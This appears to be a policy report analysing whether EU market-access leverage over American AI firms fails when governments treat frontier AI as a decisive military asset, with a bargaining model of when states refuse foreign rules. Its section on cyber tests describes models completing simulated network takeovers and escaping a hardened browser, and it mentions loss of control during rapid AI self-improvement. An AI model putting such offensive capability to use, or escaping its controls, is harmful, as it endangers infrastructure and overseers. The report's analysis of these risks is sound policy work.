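# Market leverage and strategic stakes when AI becomes a decisive military asset

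## What the argument claims

Market-access leverage is a government's power to make companies follow its rules by making compliance a condition of selling in its market. A government with a large market can use this power even on companies over which it has no other authority. Most companies comply because their sales in that market are usually worth more than the cost of complying. The European Union is the best-known user of this leverage.

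In advanced AI, a company can face the same choice when its own government regards the product as a weapon. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so their home state, the one with legal authority over them, is the United States. Suppose the EU tells one of them to change a frontier model (a model at or near the highest level of capability at its date) or stop selling it in Europe, and the US government thinks the change would weaken a military asset. European revenue and the cost of compliance are then no longer the only considerations, and the company may not be the one that decides. According to one line of argument, the home state and its companies will give up the European market sooner than accept the rule, and the EU will lose its leverage over them.

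European customers could lose a product in three ways that are easy to confuse. A state may restrict its own exports through an export control, which requires a licence before a good, software or technology goes to foreigners. A company may leave a market for commercial reasons. A state or company may also refuse to comply with a foreign rule and accept the loss of the market. The argument is about the third case. The first two can show how little a state or company minds losing sales, but neither involves a foreign rule.

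### The Brussels effect

The standard account of European regulatory power comes from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) gave its name to the way global firms spread EU rules abroad without foreign governments having to agree. A firm adjusts its product to keep its European customers, then sells the adjusted product worldwide because one production line costs less than two. Sometimes it also lobbies its own government for the same rule, so that domestic competitors bear the cost as well.

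*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out five conditions for this. The regulating jurisdiction needs a large market, judged for each firm by how much it sells there compared with at home and elsewhere. American carmakers sold almost nothing in Europe, so the EU directive on scrapped vehicles hardly affected them, while Korean and Japanese makers with many European buyers adjusted. The jurisdiction also needs regulatory capacity, meaning expert institutions with the authority to punish or exclude firms that disobey. It must prefer strict rules, because a firm that meets the strictest standard has usually met the laxer ones too. The rules must apply to targets that cannot move away, such as European consumers, rather than to capital, which can leave for another financial centre.

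The fifth condition for the Brussels effect is non-divisibility, which means that a company cannot offer a rule-following version in one market and a different version elsewhere, or would find it too expensive to do so. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, said that this condition explains the most in the theory. For example, the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, applies to every company that wants to sell chemicals in the EU, and Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet it, wherever the product was sold. Where a company can cheaply keep two versions, the EU obtains compliance only in its own market.

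Bradford expected foreign governments to do little about this. A government that dislikes an EU rule gains nothing by writing a stricter one, and she regarded sanctions and appeals to international bodies as imperfect tools. In 2001 the European Commission, the EU's executive, blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell after the American authorities had cleared it. Companies cannot merge in only some countries, so the decision ended the deal everywhere.

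The argument about AI challenges this part of Bradford's account. It depends on a home state telling its own company not to comply, rather than only objecting. Her theory does contain a hint of this difficulty, since she found the EU's regulatory capacity most limited in foreign and security policy, where member states have kept much of the authority.

### The AI Act's powers and its military exclusion

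The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The obligations on general-purpose AI models took effect early, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that a general-purpose model can perform a variety of tasks and so forms the basis for many other AI products. The frontier models behind the main chatbots are general-purpose models.

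The Commission can evaluate such a model. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level, the Commission may ask the provider to reduce the risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can first open a structured dialogue with the provider. The Commission can make any commitments the provider offers in that dialogue binding.

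The Commission can enforce these requests with fines. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) caps them at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. Grounds for a fine include refusing a requested measure and denying the Commission access to the model. Because the cap is based on worldwide turnover, a company with modest European sales can still face a large fine while it remains in the market.

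Article 2(3) excludes from the Act AI systems that anyone sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). One stated reason is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*). According to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, negotiators settled the clause in the final stages of their talks, and the line between national security and ordinary public security is hard to draw in practice.

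The clause refers only to AI systems with an exclusively military purpose and does not mention general-purpose models. A targeting tool for an army is plainly outside the Act, but the exclusion does not obviously cover a model that a company sells to insurers in Lyon and also supplies to a defence ministry.

How much this gap matters depends on the type of rule. A deployment constraint limits how a model is sold or used in a given market. A development constraint limits what may be trained or built at all, so it also limits military use. The AI Act is mainly a deployment constraint. The European Commission states that research, development and prototyping before market release fall outside it. On its face, then, the Act does not require any foreign military to give up a capability, which counts against the expectation that a government would treat it as a military threat.

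One reply relies on non-divisibility, the same property that spreads EU rules around the world. If a company maintains one model for all its customers, a safety measure it adopts for Europe also changes the model that its home state's armed forces use. But if the company can cheaply keep two versions, it can give European customers the restricted one and the defence ministry the other, without leaving either market. Much of the dispute is about which of these cases describes frontier models.

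### The premises

The parts of this argument appear in separate works on European AI policy rather than in one founding text, and people who assert one part often reject another. In order, the parts are as follows.

1. The home state believes that advanced AI confers a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Accepting the foreign constraint would cost capability or time.
3. The home state values that capability or time above the foreign sales it would lose by refusing.
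4. The home state can make its companies act accordingly.
5. Market-access leverage therefore fails.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder prevail over all rivals. The first premise requires only that governments believe AI will provide one, since they act on what they expect whether or not they are right. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) come close to asserting this premise in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations. They argue that advanced AI could change the balance of military power, and that the expectation of such shifts is already driving the competing superpowers to treat AI as a strategic priority. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for Carnegie Europe, likewise describes AI as underpinning both economic security and military power. Both claims are weaker than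 the premise, because governments routinely bargain over strategic priorities, and a technology can be very important to an army without being expected to defeat all rivals.

The closest support for the second premise is American policy. Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, describes the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a plan to prevail over China, partly by removing regulatory barriers to business. He includes among those barriers the previous administration's requirement that developers report tests of high-risk models. Csernatoni recalls Vice President JD Vance's warning in Paris in February 2025 that Europe should ease its regulation of technology. But these are complaints about regulation in general, and rules that companies dislike may not slow weapons development. Csernatoni doubts that the rules do much harm. She observes that serious developers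 already comply through documentation and quality checks, and attributes the American and Chinese lead to state-backed investment and computing power rather than to looser laws. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, adds that AI companies can gain from regulation because it helps customers trust their products.

So the second premise has to be judged separately for each kind of EU rule. A duty to keep records takes up some of a developer's staff time. An order to withdraw a model shuts the developer out of a market but leaves the model intact for use at home. The premise is most plausible for a limit on what a developer may train, which would directly affect the military asset, but the EU has mostly not asked for such limits.

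The third premise is a comparison of two losses. Negele and colleagues warn that Europe's access to leading models may depend on how far AI becomes "securitised", or treated as a matter of security. Their example is the Biden administration's diffusion framework, since revoked, which placed quantitative limits on semiconductors for 18 EU member states and controls on access to the weights of closed models (the learned numbers that make up a model). The framework shows that a US administration was prepared to restrict sales to NATO allies on security grounds, but it was an export control and not a response to any European rule.

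The same report contains the best reason to doubt the premise. It cites estimates that a single training run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if scaling continues, and infers that American firms will need reliable access to foreign markets to recover the money. The EU has roughly 440 million consumers and about 17% of world output. Negele and colleagues also think the AI Action Plan treats the worldwide spread of American AI as a core strategic interest. If they are right, foreign revenue helps pay for the next generation of the military asset, so a government that gives up the European market to protect its lead might weaken that lead.

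The fourth premise is about legal reach, and export controls give the United States a good deal of it. Negele and colleagues describe the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software. A licence requirement can keep a model out of Europe, but it does not obviously prevent a company already selling there from running the tests the Commission wants or handing over documents. To stop this, a home state would need some other law or considerable informal pressure.

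Often the state has no need to compel companies because they already want the same thing. Crum observes that since Donald Trump's re-election the US government has closely identified with the global interests of American technology firms, and that resistance to EU digital enforcement features prominently in its communications. Their agreement is not evidence of who would win a disagreement. A better test would be a company that wants to stay in Europe and comply when its government prefers that it didn't. This is plausible, since Negele and colleagues list OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic among the companies that voluntarily signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

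Some writers come close to this conclusion. Mok writes that the Brussels effect has become less effective for AI as the United States and China put competition first, using subsidies and export controls. He also gives reasons unrelated to weapons, namely divisions within Europe and the many countries that now want their own AI models. Crum also doubts that the AI Act will become the world's standard, because AI is unusually uncertain and the Act is procedural and open-ended. Negele and colleagues think Europe's main levers are of limited use, but argue that Europe can still turn market access into concrete assurances if it keeps the single market attractive and its rules predictable.

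Two cautions apply to all this testimony. First, the Brussels effect can weaken while market-access leverage holds. When a company sells a compliant version in Europe and a different one abroad, EU rules stop spreading, but European law still governs what Europeans buy. Second, leverage can fail without any company leaving the European market. Crum reports that American pressure, together with similar signals from European companies and politicians, led the Commission to consider pausing the Act's implementation. A regulator that retreats under threat has lost its leverage, but the home state has given up nothing, and the third premise remains untested.

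### Four predictions

If the premises are true, the conduct of states and companies should show it in four ways.

1. States forgo sales. A government that believes AI is decisive should be willing to block or abandon business that foreign customers are ready to pay for. If it regularly approves such business once the sums become large, it values the advantage at less than the argument requires.

2. They persist as losses mount. A ban costs little in its first month, and a government may expect to lift it soon. The harder test comes later, when domestic firms have lost income and foreign competitors have taken their customers. Foreign availability, the supply of a comparable product from outside the controlling state, brings that test forward, because it makes the control less effective while the lost sales continue. Reversal at that point would count against the third premise.

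3. Companies go along. They should obey their home state even when they would rather keep the market, and they should not be able to undo its policy by lobbying, by suing or by moving abroad. A company that holds on to its European customers against its government's wishes would be evidence against the fourth premise.

4. What is refused is a constraint and not merely a sale. A state that simply wants to keep a technology from foreigners could satisfy all three of the other predictions without any regulator having asked it for anything. The argument needs cases in which a foreign authority sets a condition, the state or company could keep the market by meeting it, and they turn it down because of what it would do to the technology at home.

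## Whether governments treat advanced AI as a decisive military asset

The first premise is about what governments expect from AI. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who brought the term "decisive strategic advantage" into discussions of AI, set the bar very high. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote his definition from 2014, under which the holder's advantages must be great enough for "complete world domination". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task.)

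*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of advantage that AI could give a state. With "subnuclear dominance", the state could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents remained intact. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also overturn the nuclear balance and do as it liked with its rivals. The prospect of either would probably be enough for a government to treat AI as decisive, since a government that expected to subdue its rivals would have little reason to worry about lost sales in Europe.

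### How AI could give one state a decisive lead

Cyber operations are the most direct route. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy most of a country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid and water systems. That would be subnuclear dominance, because the victim would still have its nuclear missiles.

AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, which works because an attacker cannot find and destroy all of the other side's weapons in a first strike. Submarines and mobile launchers survive by hiding. If AI could locate them from sensor data, the attacker could hope to destroy nearly all of them, and a good missile defence, perhaps designed with AI's help, might stop the missiles fired by the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues regard superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) as a way to speed up every later military invention.

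The remaining route is AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer that builds a world-class AI researcher working at 100 times human speed, then runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. They call this process an "intelligence recursion" and think the leader's advantage might last for years or indefinitely.

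Suppose recursive self-improvement makes AI progress ten times faster, and the leader starts it three months before its rival. In that time the leader makes two and a half years of progress at the old pace, so its short lead becomes a large gap in capability. But once the rival starts, it also moves ten times faster and still reaches each new level three months after the leader. The gap lasts only if the leader uses those three months to stop the rival, or if the leader's progress keeps accelerating.

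Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state which saw a rival approaching a monopoly on advanced AI would sabotage the rival's project. It might begin with spying and covert interference in training, then openly attack power and cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Defence would be difficult, because burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

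If they are right, a bid for monopoly would probably fail, and a government that understood this should value its lead less. But it would still fear falling behind. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superpowers to refuse to accept any large disadvantage in AI, and this defensive motive alone could lead a government to reject a foreign rule that slowed its developers.

### What cyber tests have found

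Governments have the most evidence about the cyber route. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best, Claude Opus 4.6. Its results kept improving as AISI gave it more computing power, up to the limit of the test, which suggests that a state with many chips could get more out of the same model.

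AISI soon tested a newer version of the model. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take experts. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the newest models then exceeded that trend. The estimates are least certain for the best models because only six of the tasks are eight hours or longer.

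The main weakness of the simulations is that nobody defended the networks. The attacker started with access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it cannot tell from such a test whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Under the company's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an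 ordinary user's account.

These are serious capabilities for an intelligence service, but they are still far from enough to disable a country. To do that, an attacker would have to reach many different systems at about the same time and keep them down while engineers tried to restore them. None of the tests addresses the nuclear balance. A cautious defence ministry could conclude from them that AI will matter a great deal in cyber conflict and that it cannot rule out something larger. That conclusion is weaker than the premise that AI will be a decisive military asset, but it may be enough to change policy.

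### Reasons to doubt a decisive lead

Some sceptics accept that AI will become very capable but doubt that an early lead would win wars. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that a country gains power from a new technology mainly by spreading it through its economy rather than by inventing it first. Ding and Allan Dafoe studied earlier general-purpose technologies and, in work cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, thought it unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, an army's strength depends largely on how many important weapons it has, such as drones, and someone still has to manufacture them. Negele and colleagues noted in 2025 that progress in robotics lagged behind progress on cognitive tasks, and that impressive robot demonstrations often relied on a hidden human operator.

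The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar position, which they call "AI as normal technology". They compare AI to electricity, whose effects took decades to arrive because factories and offices had to reorganise around it. Armies are also large organisations with slow procurement. But this argument is weaker for cyber operations, where a small unit can use a new model within days without manufacturing anything.

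Another doubt is whether any country could build a large enough lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very advanced AI might easily overwhelm a country with today's systems but give no decisive advantage over a country one step behind. If AI improves gradually, the leader may need to be at, say, level 30 while its rival is at level 15. They give several reasons why such a gap would be hard to open. Returns to extra computing power may diminish, in which case advancing the frontier costs more than catching up with it. Competitors can also train their own models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. On a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding the best-resourced state attackers, most observers put AI companies at two or three.

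AISI's results support this doubt. By May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the record Anthropic's model had set in April. Both companies are American, so the comparison shows how short one company's lead can be, but not how far the United States is ahead of China. If a company loses its lead within weeks, its government has less to lose from a rule that constrains only that company. A rule that applies to all of them, as the EU's AI Act does, would leave the government no unconstrained company to turn to.

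Believers in an intelligence recursion reply that the lead need not be long. At a tenfold speed-up, a one-month lead would equal ten months of progress at the old pace. Negele and colleagues placed European developers a similar distance behind the frontier in 2025 (6 to 12 months), and few people would say that this gap lets the United States dominate Europe militarily. The same gap might matter far more at a higher level of capability, but nobody has evidence about that yet.

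Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reply that a state must stay in control of its AI systems to gain a decisive advantage from them, and that rapid, careless development makes loss of control more likely. This reply applies even if the recursion is very fast. Hendrycks and colleagues agree about the danger. They think a recursion at full speed would probably lead to loss of control, and they fear that officials would accept the risk anyway if the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

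### Belief and its consequences

Even if the sceptics are right, the argument about market access could survive, since its first premise concerns only what governments believe. But it matters whether governments believe AI is decisive or only very useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race needs a finishing line, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. If AI confers a decisive advantage, the country that comes second may never recover, whereas if it is only very useful, a country that falls behind can catch up later. In that case, it makes sense to weigh six months' delay against the revenue from several hundred million consumers.

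*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a study of the United States, defines securitisation as presenting AI as a security issue to justify exceptional political and regulatory treatment. Those who present it this way may gain from doing so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that OpenAI has opposed restrictions on its use of copyrighted material on the ground that they would harm America's prospects against China. Appealing to national security makes an ordinary commercial complaint harder to refuse.

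In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, warns against the common assumption that AI's move into national security is inevitable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how such a prophecy could fulfil itself. When one country races to develop AI, its rival has reason to fear domination and starts racing too. Officials in the first country then cite the rival's conduct as proof that they were right.

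Cyber defence carries a similar risk. *AI and Cyber*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, warns that exaggerating the danger of AI attacks and treating AI as a security threat too soon could cause needless escalation. The commentary appeared soon after the Chinese model DeepSeek was released and well before AISI tested Mythos Preview, so the fear has more basis now than it had then.

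If securitisation is a choice, the first premise describes a policy that governments could reverse. A European regulator might keep more of its leverage by presenting its rules as consumer protection and avoiding anything that looks like a limit on military capability. But it could do little about a belief that came from American fear of China.

### What the American government has said and done

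Official American statements often come close to treating advanced AI as a decisive military asset. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win". In 2024, an official commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

President Trump's refusal to slow down is equally plain, but his reasons are less military. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or restrain AI, while China's president, Xi Jinping, called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* gives a fuller account,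 in which Trump compared AI to the industrial revolution and spoke of prosperity and growth. He accepted that it had some bad elements that needed careful handling, and promised that the United States would not let anyone restrain it. He could have said all this with national income in mind and no view about decisive weapons. His words support the prediction that the United States will refuse foreign constraints, but they are weaker evidence that military stakes are the cause.

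Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to a security argument the next day. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips.

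In practice, the United States has been more relaxed than the declarations suggest. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that an AGI race had not begun. Their evidence was that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and developers were publishing many frontier models for anyone to download. They also cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that neither China's public statements nor the evidence about its spending showed that it was racing. Some of this may be out of date after the cyber results of 2026 and the June order that cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

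More recently, OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. A state that regarded Astra as a decisive weapon would hardly have wanted it on general sale. However, ordinary customers received a version that refuses many cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to limit the most dangerous part, the advanced cyber functions, to a small group of testers at first. So giving different users different capabilities was practical for at least this frontier model, which makes a separate European version more plausible.

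### Whether high stakes give rivals a reason to accept limits

A government that fears a rival's AI may want to limit it by agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine this with a simple game in which two states each either race or hold back. In each cell of the table, the first number is one state's payoff according to those who favour racing, and the second is Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised figure.

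| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, unchanged | 0, unchanged |
| **Race** | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

With the first set of numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives each side a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, though both would have got 3 by holding back. The paper then lowers the payoff when both race, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff from racing alone, because the winner may gain no decisive advantage. According to the paper, only the order of the numbers matters, and racing is no longer the dominant strategy after these changes.

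The conclusion only just holds. Under the revised payoffs, a state that is certain its rival will hold back gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races with probability *p*, racing is worth 3 − 2*p* on average and holding back 3 − 3*p*, so racing is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. Restraint can survive some distrust only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. If the threat of sabotage cut the value of racing alone to 2, for example, racing would be worth 2 − *p* on average, and holding back would be better as long as *p* was below one half.

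MAIM could supply that threat, and Hendrycks and colleagues believe it would give states a motive to open their data centres to inspection, because a project that others can inspect is less likely to be attacked. They reject a voluntary pause because armed forces want the hazardous capabilities that would trigger it, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They do see a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less confident in sabotage because it risks military escalation and could only delay progress, since better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without very large data centres.

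The United States and China have taken small steps towards limits. In September 2026 they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). When Trump agreed to the alert system, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership,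 according to the same article.

After the meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI and to bar autonomous AI from major military actions. The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Even on Bessent's account, the agreement limits only how armed forces use AI, and both countries remain free to train any AI they like. Compliance would also be hard to check, because outside observers can rarely tell whether a person or a machine made a decision.

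Despite the high stakes, Washington and Beijing have accepted some limits, the ones that require them to give up the least. This gives the EU little encouragement, because each of those governments can offer the other restraint by the rival it fears, while the EU can offer only access to its market. EU rules do not reach a Chinese developer that sells nothing in Europe, so an American company that slowed its research to satisfy Brussels would get no matching delay from China. If the United States and China first agreed on a limit of their own, an EU rule with the same content would put an American company at almost no further disadvantage in the race, and the US government would have no military reason to refuse it.

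## A bargaining model of giving up a market

When a regulator requires a company to follow a rule in order to sell in its market, the company and its home state each have to decide whether the market is worth keeping, and they weigh different losses. The model below uses a few inequalities to show when they would decide differently. It is a simplification made for this report, not taken from the literature, and every figure in its examples is an assumption unless a source is named.

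### What the company and the state each weigh

Let *V* be the profit a company makes each year in a foreign market before it pays to follow that market's rules, and let *C* be the yearly cost of following them. If its only alternative is to leave and earn nothing there, the company complies when

*V* > *C*.

The company may also stay and disobey. It then keeps *V*, pays a fine and risks an order to withdraw its product. A regulator limited to fines could not enforce any rule that cost more to follow than its largest fine.

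The home state has a different concern. Suppose that following the rule would raise the probability of strategic defeat by *p*, and that defeat would cost the state *D*. The expected security cost is then *p* × *D*. Let *B* be what the state gains from the company's sales in that market, through profits, jobs, taxes and influence abroad. The state prefers refusal when

*p* × *D* > *B*.

The company would bear only a small part of *D*, so it has little commercial reason to think about *p* and can disagree with the state. If *V* exceeds *C* and *p* × *D* exceeds *B*, the company wants to comply and the state wants it to refuse. The reverse can happen when compliance costs more than the market is worth to the company but the state would like foreigners to go on using its AI.

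### A worked example

Suppose a company earns $13 billion a year in the EU, which is 20% of its $65 billion annual revenue. Suppose also that strategic defeat would cost its home state $10 trillion, and that the state gains the full $13 billion from the EU sales. The state then prefers refusal once *p* exceeds $13 billion divided by $10 trillion, which is 0.13%, or about 1 in 770.

Counting all the revenue as a gain overstates the market's value, because some of that revenue pays for chips and electricity that could have served other customers. With an assumed profit margin of 30%, *V* is $3.9 billion. A state that cared only about this profit would prefer refusal once *p* exceeded 0.039%.

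The AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be $1.95 billion for this company, or half its European profit. If the European Commission imposed that fine once a year and did nothing else, the company would rather pay it than follow a rule that cost $2.5 billion. Its home state would also prefer a fine to losing the market, and would want the company to break the rule and pay the fine once *p* exceeded about 0.02%. The EU's leverage over a very profitable company therefore depends on its power to order a model off the market.

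The result is very sensitive to *D* and to how long the rule lasts. If the company refuses a rule that stays in force for ten years, it loses ten years of sales, and *p* has to cover the same ten years. The table gives the value of *p* above which the state prefers refusal, with European sales held constant.

| Assumed cost of defeat (*D*) | One year of EU sales ($13 billion) | Ten years of EU sales ($130 billion) |
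|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 13% | Never, since the sales are worth more than *D* |
| $1 trillion | 1.3% | 13% |
| $10 trillion | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| $100 trillion | 0.013% | 0.13% |

The result is just as sensitive to *p*. If *D* is $10 trillion, a *p* of 0.01% gives an expected cost of $1 billion, one thirteenth of a year's European sales, while a *p* of 1% gives $100 billion, almost eight times those sales. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.01% risk from a 1% risk for an event that has never happened, so two honest officials could use the same formula and give opposite advice.

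Some officials might treat national independence as infinitely valuable, in which case any *p* above zero would justify refusal. The same reasoning would require the state to forbid much at home, including most public releases of powerful models. The United States let OpenAI put a restricted version of Astra on general sale, so in practice it either thinks the risk from ordinary commerce is tiny or accepts some risk for the benefits.

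*p* can also be negative. A rule that made a company protect its models better against theft, or find a dangerous fault before release, would make defeat less likely, so the home state would have a security reason to welcome the rule.

### How a state can overrule its company

Suppose the rule costs the company $0.5 billion a year to follow. Its European profit is $3.9 billion, so it gains $3.4 billion a year by complying. Suppose also that officials put *p* at 0.2%, and therefore expect a security cost of $20 billion against sales of $13 billion. They want the company to refuse, so they must shift its payoffs in favor of refusing by at least $3.4 billion a year.

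A refused export licence does this by reducing *V* to zero, so the company gains nothing by complying. The state could instead pass a law that forbids its companies to obey the foreign rule, with penalties above $3.4 billion, or threaten to cancel government contracts worth that much. It could also pay the company to refuse. By the officials' figures, refusal is worth $7 billion more than compliance, so they could afford to replace the lost $3.4 billion.

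Pressuring the regulator is a smaller sacrifice than any of these options, because the company keeps the market if the pressure works. The company's home state can bring in unrelated issues on which the regulator is weaker. Leicht told the 80,000 Hours podcast that in December 2025 the United States brought up food safety standards during talks with the UK on a technology agreement, which then stalled.

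Companies can resist government restrictions on access. In the same interview, Leicht proposed that countries host data centres for AI companies in return for a written promise of the same models that American customers get. If Washington later restricted access, the companies would lobby for an exception to avoid breaking their contracts. The interviewer, Tom Reed, doubted that such lobbying would have much effect when the stakes were high. Leicht replied that a model that any American firm can buy cannot pose a very severe security risk, so the companies would have a good chance of winning an exception for it. For models available only to vetted users, he thought allies would also have to meet common security standards.

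Leicht and Reed's disagreement was about export restrictions rather than foreign rules, but it fits the model. Lobbying draws officials' attention to the size of *B* but does not reduce *p* × *D*. It can change the decision when *B* and *p* × *D* are close, but is much less likely to do so when officials believe *p* × *D* is many times larger.

### When a rule costs no military capability

*p* depends mostly on the type of rule. A deployment constraint might require any model sold in the EU to refuse certain cyber requests. If the product is divisible, the company can sell a restricted version in Europe and give its own country's armed forces the full one. The armed forces lose nothing, so *p* is close to zero and the state has no military reason to object. The company complies as long as *V* exceeds *C*, which now includes the cost of maintaining two versions. In this case, the argument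 that high stakes defeat market leverage fails.

A determined government could still claim that *p* was above zero. The Commission can evaluate a model, and what its evaluators learn might reach a hostile intelligence service. Preparing the European version also takes engineers away from the next model. With *D* at $10 trillion, an official who believes the added risk is just 0.13% can justify giving up a year's sales. But the company could address these worries in ways that cost less than leaving Europe, for instance by having evaluators work on its own premises and hiring more engineers.

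Suppose the company maintains a single model for everyone, so that a change it makes for Europe also affects the state's armed forces. Besides accepting the rule or giving up the market, the state can pay *K* for a separate military version. Giving up the market is the cheapest option only if *B* is smaller than both *p* × *D* and *K*. If a separate version costs $1 billion and the European market is worth $13 billion, the state should pay for the separate version rather than give up the market, however large *D* is.

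Much therefore depends on the cost of a second version. Training a frontier model twice from scratch could cost more than the market is worth. But developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse requests, and they add filters that screen what users ask. Both steps cost far less than the initial training. OpenAI's different levels of access to Astra suggest that *K* can be low for this kind of rule.

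A company could not get around a development constraint by dividing its product. Suppose the EU closed its market to any company that trained a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Training a separate military version above that limit would break the rule too. If officials believed that the delay from obeying the rule raised the chance of defeat by 1%, they would expect it to cost $100 billion, and would give up more than seven years of European sales to avoid it. They might try to divide the industry instead, with one firm obeying the limit and selling in Europe while another trained larger models for the defence ministry. But the firm selling in Europe would have a weaker product, and the firm serving the military would earn no European revenue.

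The AI Act mainly constrains deployment, so the United States has little military reason to refuse most of it. It would have a strong military reason to refuse a European limit on training.

### What a state loses with the market

So far *B* has covered the value of foreign sales but not what the money pays for. As Negele and colleagues observed, that money helps fund training, so losing a market can weaken the military asset the state wants to protect.

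Let *q* be the probability of defeat that losing the market would add. The state now prefers refusal when

(*p* − *q*) × *D* > *B*.

A larger *D* is no longer enough to justify refusal, because it multiplies both risks. If *q* is at least as large as *p*, refusing is a mistake however terrible defeat would be. Suppose *D* is $10 trillion and *p* is 0.5%. If *q* is zero, accepting the rule has an expected cost of $50 billion, which exceeds the $13 billion of sales, so the state refuses. If *q* is 0.4%, the net security benefit of refusing is only $10 billion, which is less than the sales, so the state should accept the rule.

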